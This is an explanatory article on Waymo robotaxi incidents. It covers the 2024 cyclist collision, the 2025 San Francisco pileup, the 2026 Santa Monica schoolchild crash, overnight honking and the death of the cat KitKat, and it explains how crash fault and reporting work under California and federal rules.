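# Waymo incidents that drew public scrutiny in San Francisco and elsewhere

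## How fault is decided when a car has no driver

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software, with no human driver in the car. In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the testing and deployment of driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to carry passengers in them. In August 2023, the CPUC voted to let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, run taxi services in San Francisco (Mission Local, 2025). By late 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County by its own count, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives* (2026) put the whole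 fleet at 4,000 cars and reported a plan to reach 20,000 within 14 months. By November 2026, Waymo had 13 operating areas across the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* (2026).

A few incidents have shaped public debate about driverless cars. In 2024 a Waymo struck a cyclist. In January 2025 another driver caused a fatal pileup that included a Waymo, and that October a Waymo killed a neighbourhood cat. Emergency crews have repeatedly complained that robotaxis get in their way. Coverage of these events tends to treat four questions as one, though they can have different answers.

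### Four questions about one crash

- Was the robotaxi involved? It was if it was present in the chain of events of the crash, whatever the cause.
- Was it at fault? It was if it broke a traffic rule or a duty of care in a way that caused the harm.
- Was the harm avoidable? It was if a competent driver in the same position could have prevented it, whether or not anyone broke a rule.
- Who is answerable? This is the person or company that must pay, accept a penalty or change something afterwards.

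Suppose a robotaxi is stopped at a red light when a driver looking at a phone hits it from behind and pushes it into a pedestrian on the crossing. The robotaxi is involved in the crash, since it hits the pedestrian, but it is not at fault, because it had stopped where the law required and the driver behind had not. A competent human driver in its place could not have prevented the injury either, because the car would have been pushed forward even with the brake pressed. The driver behind owes the pedestrian compensation, usually paid by an insurer. Waymo must still report the crash to the authorities.

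The answers change if the robotaxi was moving and braked hard for a plastic bag. The driver behind might still be at fault for following too closely, but the harm was avoidable because a competent driver in the robotaxi's place would not have braked. Federal regulators investigated Cruise for hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 once the company had issued a software recall. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

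### Who writes the record

If police attend the crash, their report is usually the first record. The officer notes the damage and the positions of the vehicles, takes statements from witnesses and, in California, normally names a main cause, often with the section of the Vehicle Code that someone broke. A robotaxi has no driver to interview, so the officer depends on the company for its account of the crash and the car's video. Insurers give weight to the officer's opinion of the cause, but it does not bind a court. California releases the report only to people with a stake in the crash.

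The company writes the collision report that goes to the DMV. According to the California State Assembly paper, the older rules required only companies with a testing permit to file one, although those with a deployment permit did so anyway. Regulations that the DMV adopted in April 2026 require every permit holder to file, using the same format as the federal reports. A DMV report can establish that a crash took place and how the company describes it, but it contains no ruling on fault.

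Politicians have nonetheless treated the number of reports as a measure of danger. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Supporting California State Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024), a resolution that passed 11 to 0, cited 690 collision reports in support of a bill to require human safety operators in heavy autonomous vehicles. Such a total counts every reported collision involving an autonomous vehicle, whether it hit a bus or a bus hit it. The reports were also weak evidence about heavy vehicles, since California did not allow autonomous vehicles of that weight on its roads at the time.

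The federal equivalent is the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. Its definition of involvement is wide. A robotaxi counts as involved if it touches another road user or property, and also if someone merely alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. The order applies if the driving software was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. There are two deadlines:

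- The company has five days from learning of the crash if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle in the crash struck a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist, if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle needed a tow.
- For lesser crashes it has until the 15th of the following month. These are reportable if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that sum the company must still report if its car was the only vehicle involved, or if its car struck another vehicle or an object.

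Waymo would therefore have five days to report the hypothetical crash at the red light, even though its car did nothing wrong. But if a human driver scrapes a waiting robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the crash need not appear in the federal figures. The category of vulnerable road users covers only people, so it excludes animals such as KitKat, the cat that a Waymo killed in 2025.

The company also writes the narrative in its crash reports to NHTSA. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it must file whether or not it has verified the facts or agrees with them, and it must update the report if it learns something materially new, but it has no duty to seek out new information. The company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA also removes personal information,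 the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9654* (2025) is the tracking site's republished copy of a report Waymo filed under the previous version of the order. According to Waymo's narrative, one of its cars was stopped at a red light in San Francisco on an afternoon in January 2025 when a cyclist riding against traffic came through the intersection and made contact with the driver's side. The public version omits the street names and the day. If the narrative is accurate, the robotaxi was involved but not at fault. However, the report does not include the cyclist's account, and readers cannot check Waymo's. The site warns that involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

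Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, so NHTSA does not adjust the federal crash counts for mileage, and it advises caution in comparing one company with another. The agency uses the reports mainly to choose crashes for follow-up. It can inspect vehicles, demand further information, open a defect investigation and seek a recall. A recall addresses a safety defect across a fleet and does not determine who caused a particular collision.

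The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal body that investigates a small share of road crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate. Its own investigators write the report, usually after many months, and can draw on company data that the public never sees. The NTSB determines a "probable cause", which can come close to addressing whether a crash was avoidable but is not a finding of legal fault. Federal law bars using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations after a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

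The remaining record is the civil claim, in which an injured person sues the company, another driver or both. Each side gives its own account in court filings, and the claimant can demand video and driving data that a public report omits. Unlike the other records, a civil claim can lead to a ruling on fault by a judge or jury, who in California can divide it by percentage among several parties. But most claims settle first, normally without a ruling and often without a public account, so many robotaxi crashes never receive a binding decision on fault.

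### The ticket that police could not write

A robotaxi can also break a traffic rule without hitting anything, and the usual record of that is a ticket. On September 27, 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. State law required officers to issue a moving violation to a driver or operator. The car had neither, so nobody was answerable for the violation under the traffic code. In a line that spread widely, the department wrote on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Associated Press story in Rapid City Post, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*, 2025). The officers had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

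The gap applied only to moving violations. San Francisco could always give robotaxis parking tickets, because those are issued to the vehicle. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in the city in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 through mid-July, according to city data that Maxwell cites. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008. A Waymo spokesperson said the company pays them and is working to improve how its cars park.

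California had already passed a law to deal with moving violations by the time of the San Bruno stop, but it was not yet in force. Assembly Bill 1777, which Assembly Member Phil Ting wrote and the Legislature passed in 2024, sets out duties towards emergency crews and creates a document called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Police have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. The procedure appears in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry:

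- An officer who sees an alleged violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
- The officer leaves the notice in the car, where the company keeps the registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, it goes to the company's address.
- The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit falls to 24 hours if the officer has asked for priority review because the driving appeared to put others at risk of injury.
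- A company that misses the deadline may face restriction, suspension or loss of its permit.

The notice has to identify the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the date, time and place. It must also confirm that the driving software was engaged. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

Ting said the bill would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", but the law sets no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose a licence. In June 2026 the California State Assembly paper called it unclear what action, if any, the DMV might take on receiving a notice. Headlines such as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* therefore overstated what the law does. The DMV does now have a wider choice of sanctions. It could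 once only suspend or revoke a permit, but under the April 2026 rules it can also limit a company's fleet size, its area, its speed or the weather in which it drives, as set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Repeated notices could presumably support such a limit.

It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because neither individual notices to Waymo nor a count of them appears to have become public by early December 2026. The DMV can act without a ticket or a court ruling, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to a spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

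Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of these notices, and the Assembly paper found no clear way for police to check that the company has sent one. The state therefore relies on the company to hand over complaints against itself, just as it relies on the company to describe its own crashes.

### The Cruise crash and the paused video

A 2023 crash in San Francisco had already shown what can go wrong with that arrangement. On the night of October 2, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet at about 7 miles an hour. Mission Local reported that she suffered broken arms and legs and a head injury.

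The driver who fled was at fault for the first impact. The dragging was a second, avoidable harm, because a competent driver who had just hit a person would have found out where she was before driving on. The car's own body hid her from its sensors. Experts told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles have no sensors underneath because dirt would soon disable them.

Cruise had to answer for what it left out of its account of the crash as well as for what its car did. When it showed the DMV a video of the crash, it allegedly paused the recording before the dragging began. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise never got them back. Cruise also paid the victim a large settlement, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service.

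Waymo was not involved in that crash but came under the same suspicion. Two years later, it declined to release video of KitKat's death. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and advises the state of California, then told Mission Local that the company had not paid attention to the details of the Cruise case.

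## Collisions with people: the 2024 cyclist, the 2025 pileup and the 2026 schoolchild

### The cyclist behind the truck

Four months after the Cruise crash, on the afternoon of February 6, 2024, a Waymo hit a cyclist at 17th and Mississippi streets in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighbourhood. The intersection is a four-way stop. The most detailed account is in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7075*, a copy of what Waymo told NHTSA. Despite the usual redactions, the month, the time and the details match. Waymo described this sequence:

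1. The robotaxi, heading west, stopped at its stop sign. A delivery truck coming the other way had reached its own sign first and was already in the middle of the intersection.
2. The robotaxi took its turn and drove in to go straight across.
3. A cyclist was riding behind the truck, which hid the bicycle from the robotaxi's sensors. The industry's word for a road user in this position is "occluded". The cyclist entered the intersection without stopping or yielding and turned sharply left, across the robotaxi's path.
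4. The cyclist came into view as the robotaxi passed the back of the truck. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the cyclist before it came to a halt.

The report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph and the cyclist's injuries as minor. The robotaxi stayed in the intersection for about a minute, then drove off, and a Waymo roadside worker had to bring it back.

Almost all of this account comes from Waymo. Police told Mission Local only that they had found an autonomous vehicle and a cyclist whose injuries were not life-threatening. The fire department said paramedics assessed the cyclist and did not take them to hospital. Neither mentioned the truck, the stop signs or the braking, and the cyclist's own account does not appear to be public. Before publishing *Waymo autonomous vehicle injures San Francisco cyclist*, KTVU asked Waymo whether it would release video, and the company replied by resending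 its earlier statement.

According to that statement, which *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024) printed in full, the truck "progressed through the intersection" and "then" the robotaxi moved in, so a reader could suppose that the truck had gone. In the federal report, the truck was still in the intersection. The statement also left out the robotaxi's departure from the scene and, although it helped Waymo's case, the cyclist's failure to stop.

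Shamann Walton, who represented the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, posted the news that afternoon and added, "So much for safety." The DMV told Reuters the next day that it was reviewing the crash, and the police said they were investigating its cause (*Waymo robotaxi accident with San Francisco cyclist draws regulatory review*, 2024). According to a headline in OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Collides with Cyclist in San Francisco, Prompting Regulatory Review* (2024), a federal agency was also gathering details. None of the three agencies appears to have published a finding.

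If Waymo's account is right, the cyclist was at fault, because California requires cyclists, like drivers, to stop at stop signs. It is less clear whether the crash was avoidable. The robotaxi drove past the back of a truck while its sensors could not detect what was behind it. One reader of Mission Local's story asked why a car that can calculate its braking distance would enter an area its sensors can't cover too fast to stop in time. At 11 mph, a human driver who took a second to react would travel about 16 feet before braking and need some 22 feet in total to stop on dry pavement. Even a computer that reacted almost instantly would need about 6 feet. Waiting a few seconds for the truck to clear would have brought the cyclist into view.

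But drivers at four-way stops routinely set off while an oncoming vehicle is still clearing the intersection, because the two pass side by side. The cyclist would have passed safely by following the truck straight across. The danger arose because the cyclist, who should have stopped first, turned left. Many competent drivers would have gone when the robotaxi did, though a cautious one would probably have waited. Without the video, outsiders cannot tell how much warning the robotaxi had.

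### The pileup at Sixth and Harrison

On the evening of January 19, 2025, a Tesla ran at high speed into a line of cars that included an empty Waymo near Sixth and Harrison streets in San Francisco. The crash killed one person and a dog.

News accounts disagree about which vehicles hit which. Waymo's report to NHTSA, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9724*, gives the clearest sequence of events. The Waymo had stopped in a queue in the middle of three lanes, and another car had stopped behind it. The Tesla, which the report calls an SUV, hit that car and pushed it into the Waymo's rear bumper. As the Waymo spun clockwise, the front of the Tesla hit its passenger side. The Waymo's rear then struck the corner of a car that had just started moving. Waymo attributes the details of the spin and the second impact to the police.

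Waymo's report accounts for at least six vehicles, including the Tesla. The San Francisco District Attorney's *HONOLULU MAN CHARGED WITH VEHICULAR MANSLAUGHTER IN CONNECTION TO FATAL COLLISION* (2025) states that the Tesla struck at least six others, for a total of at least seven. The fire department also counted seven vehicles, and eight people, that night, according to NBC Bay Area. Seven is therefore the best figure, and most reports of six leave out the Tesla.

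Some coverage put the Tesla's speed at 98 mph, a figure the car news site MotorBiscuit attributed to Waymo's crash data. A robotaxi's sensors could plausibly measure the speed of a car approaching from behind, but the public federal report gives only "an extreme rate of speed" and the District Attorney announced no figure, so the number should be treated as Waymo's. MotorBiscuit also wrote that the Waymo "slammed into the cars ahead of it", killing the victims. The Waymo touched another car only after two impacts had thrown it there, and neither the federal report nor the District Attorney links that contact to the death.

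Police arrested the Tesla's driver, then aged 66. Moments before the pileup, a black Tesla had hit four vehicles on a nearby freeway off-ramp. One of the victims said it was the same car, according to KTVU's *Tesla driver arrested after 1 killed in 7-car crash in San Francisco*. Eight months later, the District Attorney charged the driver with felony vehicular manslaughter, reckless driving and three counts of hit and run. The driver pleaded not guilty to all charges on September 23, 2025. The court released the driver without bail, on condition that the driver give up their licence and not drive, and set a prehearing conference for November 7, 2025. No later ruling appears to have been publicly reported. One possible defence is the driver's early claim to investigators that the car failed to slow when the brake was pressed, reported in flyingpenguin's *SF Tesla Kills Two in 100MPH Crash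 Like a Cruise Missile*, a blog post whose headline misstates the death toll.

Whatever the court decides, the Waymo was not at fault for the crash. A competent human driver stopped in the same queue could not have avoided it either.

The headlines still featured the Waymo prominently. KTVU's first-night headline, *Waymo among vehicles hit in deadly 7-car crash in San Francisco*, was accurate but singled out one of the struck cars. Shaban, an investigative reporter at NBC Bay Area, then wrote that, according to federal records, this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a "truly autonomous vehicle", meaning one with nobody in the driver's seat. The story said plainly that nobody was blaming the Waymo. The claim is correct if "involve" includes merely being struck and if cars with safety drivers are excluded. An Uber test car with a human safety driver had hit and killed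 a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. That crash is much better evidence about the dangers of the technology, because the automated car itself hit the victim.

In July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco ran a similar headline, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo said another car hit the woman as she pushed a cart across a Los Angeles street, then swerved into the oncoming lane and hit the Waymo.

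### The schoolchild in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, in Los Angeles County. The collision caused only minor injuries, but it has raised harder questions about Waymo's own driving than any other. This time the basic facts come from an outside body, the NTSB. Its preliminary findings, released on March 3 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draw on video from a school security camera as well as from the car.

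The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan, whose job is to advise the cars from a distance, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The girl did not need an ambulance.

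The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet back, which a car travelling at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not said how fast the robotaxi was going inside the slower zone.

NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026), the notice that opened its inquiry five days after the crash, gives a slightly different account, in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, since its investigators had the video. In both accounts, a large vehicle hid her until she was almost in the robotaxi's path.

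#### Six miles an hour or fourteen

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo defended the robotaxi by saying it had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the same car at 14 mph would have carried more than five times as much kinetic energy.

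The model is presumably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which Waymo introduced in 2022 to represent an unusually good human driver who is sober and never looks away from the danger. Slides by Victor (2021), Waymo's director of safety research, show that the company fitted the model to the response times of real drivers who were watching the road. In an earlier test, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The NIEON driver prevented 62% of them and Waymo's software prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report.

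The Robot Report pointed out that Waymo had released no video of the crash, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure. The model behind the figure is also limited, because a model of response times estimates how soon a driver brakes once a hazard appears, not how fast a careful driver would have been going beforehand on a street beside a school at drop-off time, with a line of stopped cars along one side. By writing "in this same situation", Waymo seems to assume that the human driver would have been going 17 mph from the start.

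Waymo's own numbers suggest that the starting speed was decisive. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. If the robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6, the difference of the squares is

17² − 6² = 253,

which is just under 16². A car that began to brake at the same point and just as hard, but from 15 mph, would have stopped before it reached the girl. The modelled human brakes later, and the corresponding sum is 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have needed to be going a little under 10 mph. These are rough calculations from rounded figures. Still, 15 mph was the legal limit 40 feet earlier, and it is not an extravagant speed to ask of a driver who has just left a school gate.

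In its notice, NHTSA said that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that it would examine whether the robotaxi had used "appropriate caution". Obeying the speed limit does not prove that it did, since a competent driver goes below the limit when conditions call for it.

Santa Monica police said that, based on preliminary information, the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, that many human drivers do not, and that the collision would have been "a lot more severe" at a higher speed. His comparison with the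 drivers who actually use such streets is fair, but it does not settle whether the crash was avoidable.

The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a federal defect investigation. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the crash, and asked how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children and how often each car had driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions but not the answers. The NTSB is still working to determine a probable cause, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026. A separate, newer NHTSA query covers 2,895 vehicles and concerns Waymos that passed school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

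### Who counts the faults

Three crashes are too few to show how often Waymo is at fault. Measuring that requires fault determinations for a large number of crashes, which NHTSA's crash data don't include.

When the pileup happened, federal records listed about 30 injury collisions involving driverless Waymos since July 2021. Waymo said that human drivers had caused nearly all of them and that it expected to pay liability claims for two, Shaban reported. An expected payout is a reasonable but imperfect sign of fault. The other side has had a chance to press its case, but insurers settle some weak claims to save the cost of fighting them, and some injured people never file.

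In a larger study using the same approach, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer claims for property damage and injury. Insurance claims are better evidence of fault than crash reports because Waymo does not write the whole file, but Waymo did co-author the study.

NHTSA investigated an earlier group of Waymo incidents, including 17 minor collisions, and found that some involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", EVMagz reported. One car had driven into a utility pole. Nobody reported an injury, and the agency closed the case in 2025 after Waymo had recalled 672 vehicles over the pole crash and 1,212 over collisions with gates and chains, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. These crashes are clearer evidence of bad driving than the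 pileup, because no other driver could be blamed.

Waymo's best-known safety figures include crashes "regardless of who was at fault", so a crash like the pileup counts against the company. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have over the same distance in its cities. By its estimate, that is 27 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 30. It also reports 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 83% fewer that injure cyclists.

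### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

The transport writer Zipper (2026) collected independent researchers' doubts about such figures in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that outsiders lack the raw data and have seen no unbiased analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes datasets of its crashes and their locations. Missy Cummings said that a safety record means little without details of how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo pointed to an audit by the German company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards.

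Waymo's driving may also not be comparable to the human driving it is measured against. Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while human drivers also use faster roads. About half of its California mileage was without passengers. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, calculated how that affects the number of people hurt inside the car. If a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, it holds half a person on average. A taxi with the same passengers also has a driver, so it averages one and a half people. Even if both crashed equally often, the robotaxi would have a third as many occupants to injure. The difference in occupancy does not explain Waymo's lower figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

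Koopman also argued that a major software update should "reset the odometer", because miles driven by an older version are weak evidence of how a new one will perform. Victor told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing.

The sharpest disagreement is over deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although it was not directly responsible for either. That rate, one per 64 million miles, looks worse than the roughly one death per 80 million miles for American drivers, but the two are counted differently. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas Raifman's calculation counts a whole death against Waymo for a crash in which a Tesla hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. Two deaths are also too few to show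 a meaningful difference, since the national rate would produce about 1.6 over 127 million miles.

Raifman, Koopman and Victor all accept that Waymo has not driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more events to count, but Zipper objected that data on serious injuries are more often missing. Waymo's evidence on injuries is much stronger than anyone's evidence on deaths.

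Zipper's last argument, that robotaxis may increase total driving, would apply even if Waymo were right about all of this. Cheap, pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel further by car, and the cars also drive empty between fares. If robotaxis crashed 20% less per mile but total driving rose by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes overall (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The reductions Waymo reports are far larger than 20%, so driving would have to rise by far more than 30% to cancel them out.

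## Overnight honking and the death of the cat KitKat

### Honking in a parking lot

Robotaxis can also disturb people in ways that crash statistics don't cover. In the summer of 2024, Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco's South of Market district and sent idle cars there. Neighbours began to hear honking in July, often early in the morning. One neighbour, Randol White, woke to it at about 4 a.m., according to ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024). Another, Russell Pofsky, said he had been woken more often in two weeks of honking than in the previous 20 years.

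The cars were honking at each other because Waymo had recently programmed them to honk when another car reversed too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. Cars often reverse near each other in a crowded lot, and these cars were empty, so there was nobody in them to warn. *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won't stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who said the feature worked well in the city but that Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

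Sophia Tung, whose window overlooked the lot, had been waking before dawn for more than two weeks, according to The Star's *Endless honking of Waymo's driverless taxis wakes a neighbourhood* (2024). She set up a livestream of the cars with relaxing hip-hop music, which also let outsiders check whether Waymo had fixed the problem. By August 14, Waymo said it had updated the software, and that morning's stream showed scores of cars moving around the lot without mass honking, Marcus reported. The first fix seems to have worked for at least one night, but this is thin evidence that it lasted, because residents had heard the honking at irregular times.

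Waymo does not appear to have broken a traffic rule, since drivers may use a horn to warn of a collision. But it could have avoided the honking, because testing the cars in the lot overnight would have revealed the problem. Federal crash reporting did not apply because there was no crash, and the pressure on Waymo came from neighbours and reporters.

### Three accounts of KitKat's death

KitKat was a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a corner shop on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. The owner, Mike Zeidan, had taken him in six years earlier to catch mice, and people in the nearby bars knew the cat as the Mayor of 16th Street. At about 11:40 p.m. on October 27, 2025, a Waymo that had stopped outside the shop to pick up passengers ran over KitKat as it left. He died at an emergency veterinary clinic.

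Waymo took three days to confirm that its car had killed KitKat. The company told Mission Local (2025) that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away." But the next morning, two people who had been leaving a bar when it happened told the news site that the cat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before going underneath. A third witness, who was driving past, said the Waymo had swung out from the kerb and across a bus lane faster than a human driver would have.

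Zeidan had footage from the shop's security camera but held it back until early December. Mission Local (2025) reported that KitKat was under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. The video also showed a woman crouching by the front right tyre. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), she was Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat at a nearby bar 20 minutes earlier. She had seen him walk under the front of the car and was trying to coax him out, but he retreated towards the back. She wondered whether to scream or hit one of the car's cameras, but "sort of froze".

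| | Waymo's statement | The two witnesses | The shop video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 30 | October 31 | Early December |
| The cat | "Darted under" the departing car | Sat in front for about seven seconds, then went underneath | Stayed underneath for about 25 seconds |
| People beside the car | None mentioned | None mentioned in the published account | A woman crouching at the front right tyre |
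| The car's departure | As the cat went under | As the cat headed for the pavement | Within seconds of the woman backing away |

The witnesses' version fits the video if KitKat first sat in front of the car and then spent 25 seconds beneath it. Waymo's version is much harder to reconcile with the witnesses' version or the video. KitKat did move at the last moment, but he was already under the car, and "darted under" naturally means that he had just arrived. Nobody could be expected to avoid a cat that ran under a moving car, but KitKat had been there for 25 seconds, and the person kneeling beside him was a warning of the hazard.

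Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, told The New York Times that the company had viewed the car's own footage shortly after the death, so Waymo could not blame the error on missing information. Her description of the footage matched the shop video. Barna said Waymo had left Brigman out to avoid suggesting that she was to blame for the cat moving to the back of the car. In a statement to Mission Local, the company said it "did not want this pedestrian to feel badly".

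That is a plausible reason for not drawing attention to a bystander, especially when people in the neighbourhood were upset. But Waymo could have said that the cat went under the car while the car was stationary without mentioning her. Leaving her out also omitted the fact most awkward for the company, that a person had been trying to deal with the problem in full view of the car. Waymo has not released its own video.

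### What the car could have known

Barna confirmed that Waymos have no sensors underneath. She said the design leaves no blind spots around the car but, as with a human-driven car, gives no view of the road below it. Zeidan and Brigman both want Waymo to add sensors under the cars.

Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* (2025), a newsletter article broadly favourable to robotaxis, explains why they have difficulty detecting things underneath them. Sensors under a car would get dirty and take knocks from kerbs and debris. Sensors mounted elsewhere have trouble with very close objects. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, typically cannot resolve an object nearer than 30 to 50 centimetres. A robotaxi therefore has to infer what is directly beneath it from what it detected earlier.

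Whether it can do so is in dispute. Missy Cummings, the George Mason University professor, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he sat in front of it. She believed it lacked "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. She said anything that goes under the car is "forgotten about immediately" because autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory".

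That is too strong as a general claim, because Waymo has worked for years on keeping track of hidden objects. In 2020 its researchers published SoDA, a tracking method designed to keep estimating an object's position while something else hid it. *Occupancy Flow Fields*, a 2022 paper by another group at the company, describes an attempt to predict where road users who were not yet visible might appear. But neither paper shows that a Waymo in 2025 could keep track of a cat underneath it, since the research mainly concerns traffic hidden behind other objects and Waymo may not have put either method into its cars.

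Cummings's narrower point, that the car did not act on the cat's presence, fits what happened, but the reason is unknown. The software may have failed to recognise KitKat as an animal, lost track of him once he disappeared, or wrongly inferred that he had come out the other side. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University suspected poor training on how to react to animals. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said it is hard to predict what an animal will do when a car moves. The car's logs could presumably settle the question. Cummings also asked whether the car had detected the impact and alerted remote staff and, if so, what they did. Waymo had not answered such questions when she raised them.

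The car could detect one clue, which was Brigman standing in its path. Barna said it pulled away once the pedestrian had moved, which suggests that the software treated her only as an obstacle. Matthew Wansley, a Cardozo School of Law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymos are good at predicting people's movements and can follow a police officer's hand signals. He thought the car probably could not work out that a person crouching to look underneath it might mean trouble. He said people draw such conclusions constantly, but he expected that doing so would be hard for driving software.

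Brigman also had no way to communicate with the car. Passengers can reach Waymo's staff through a button on the screen or in the app, but the only official option for someone on the pavement was to scan a code on the outside of the car, which opened a web page with contact details. That is of little use when a car is about to move. She later wondered whether she should have stood in front of it, but her partner told her that would have been far too risky.

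### Would a human driver have waited?

Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, believes a human driver would have stopped and asked whether everything was all right. Several readers of Mission Local disagreed after watching the video. One pointed out that a driver cannot see the ground by the front kerbside wheel. Another said they would drive away for their own safety if a stranger shouted at the car. A taxi driver looking at a phone at midnight might not have noticed anything.

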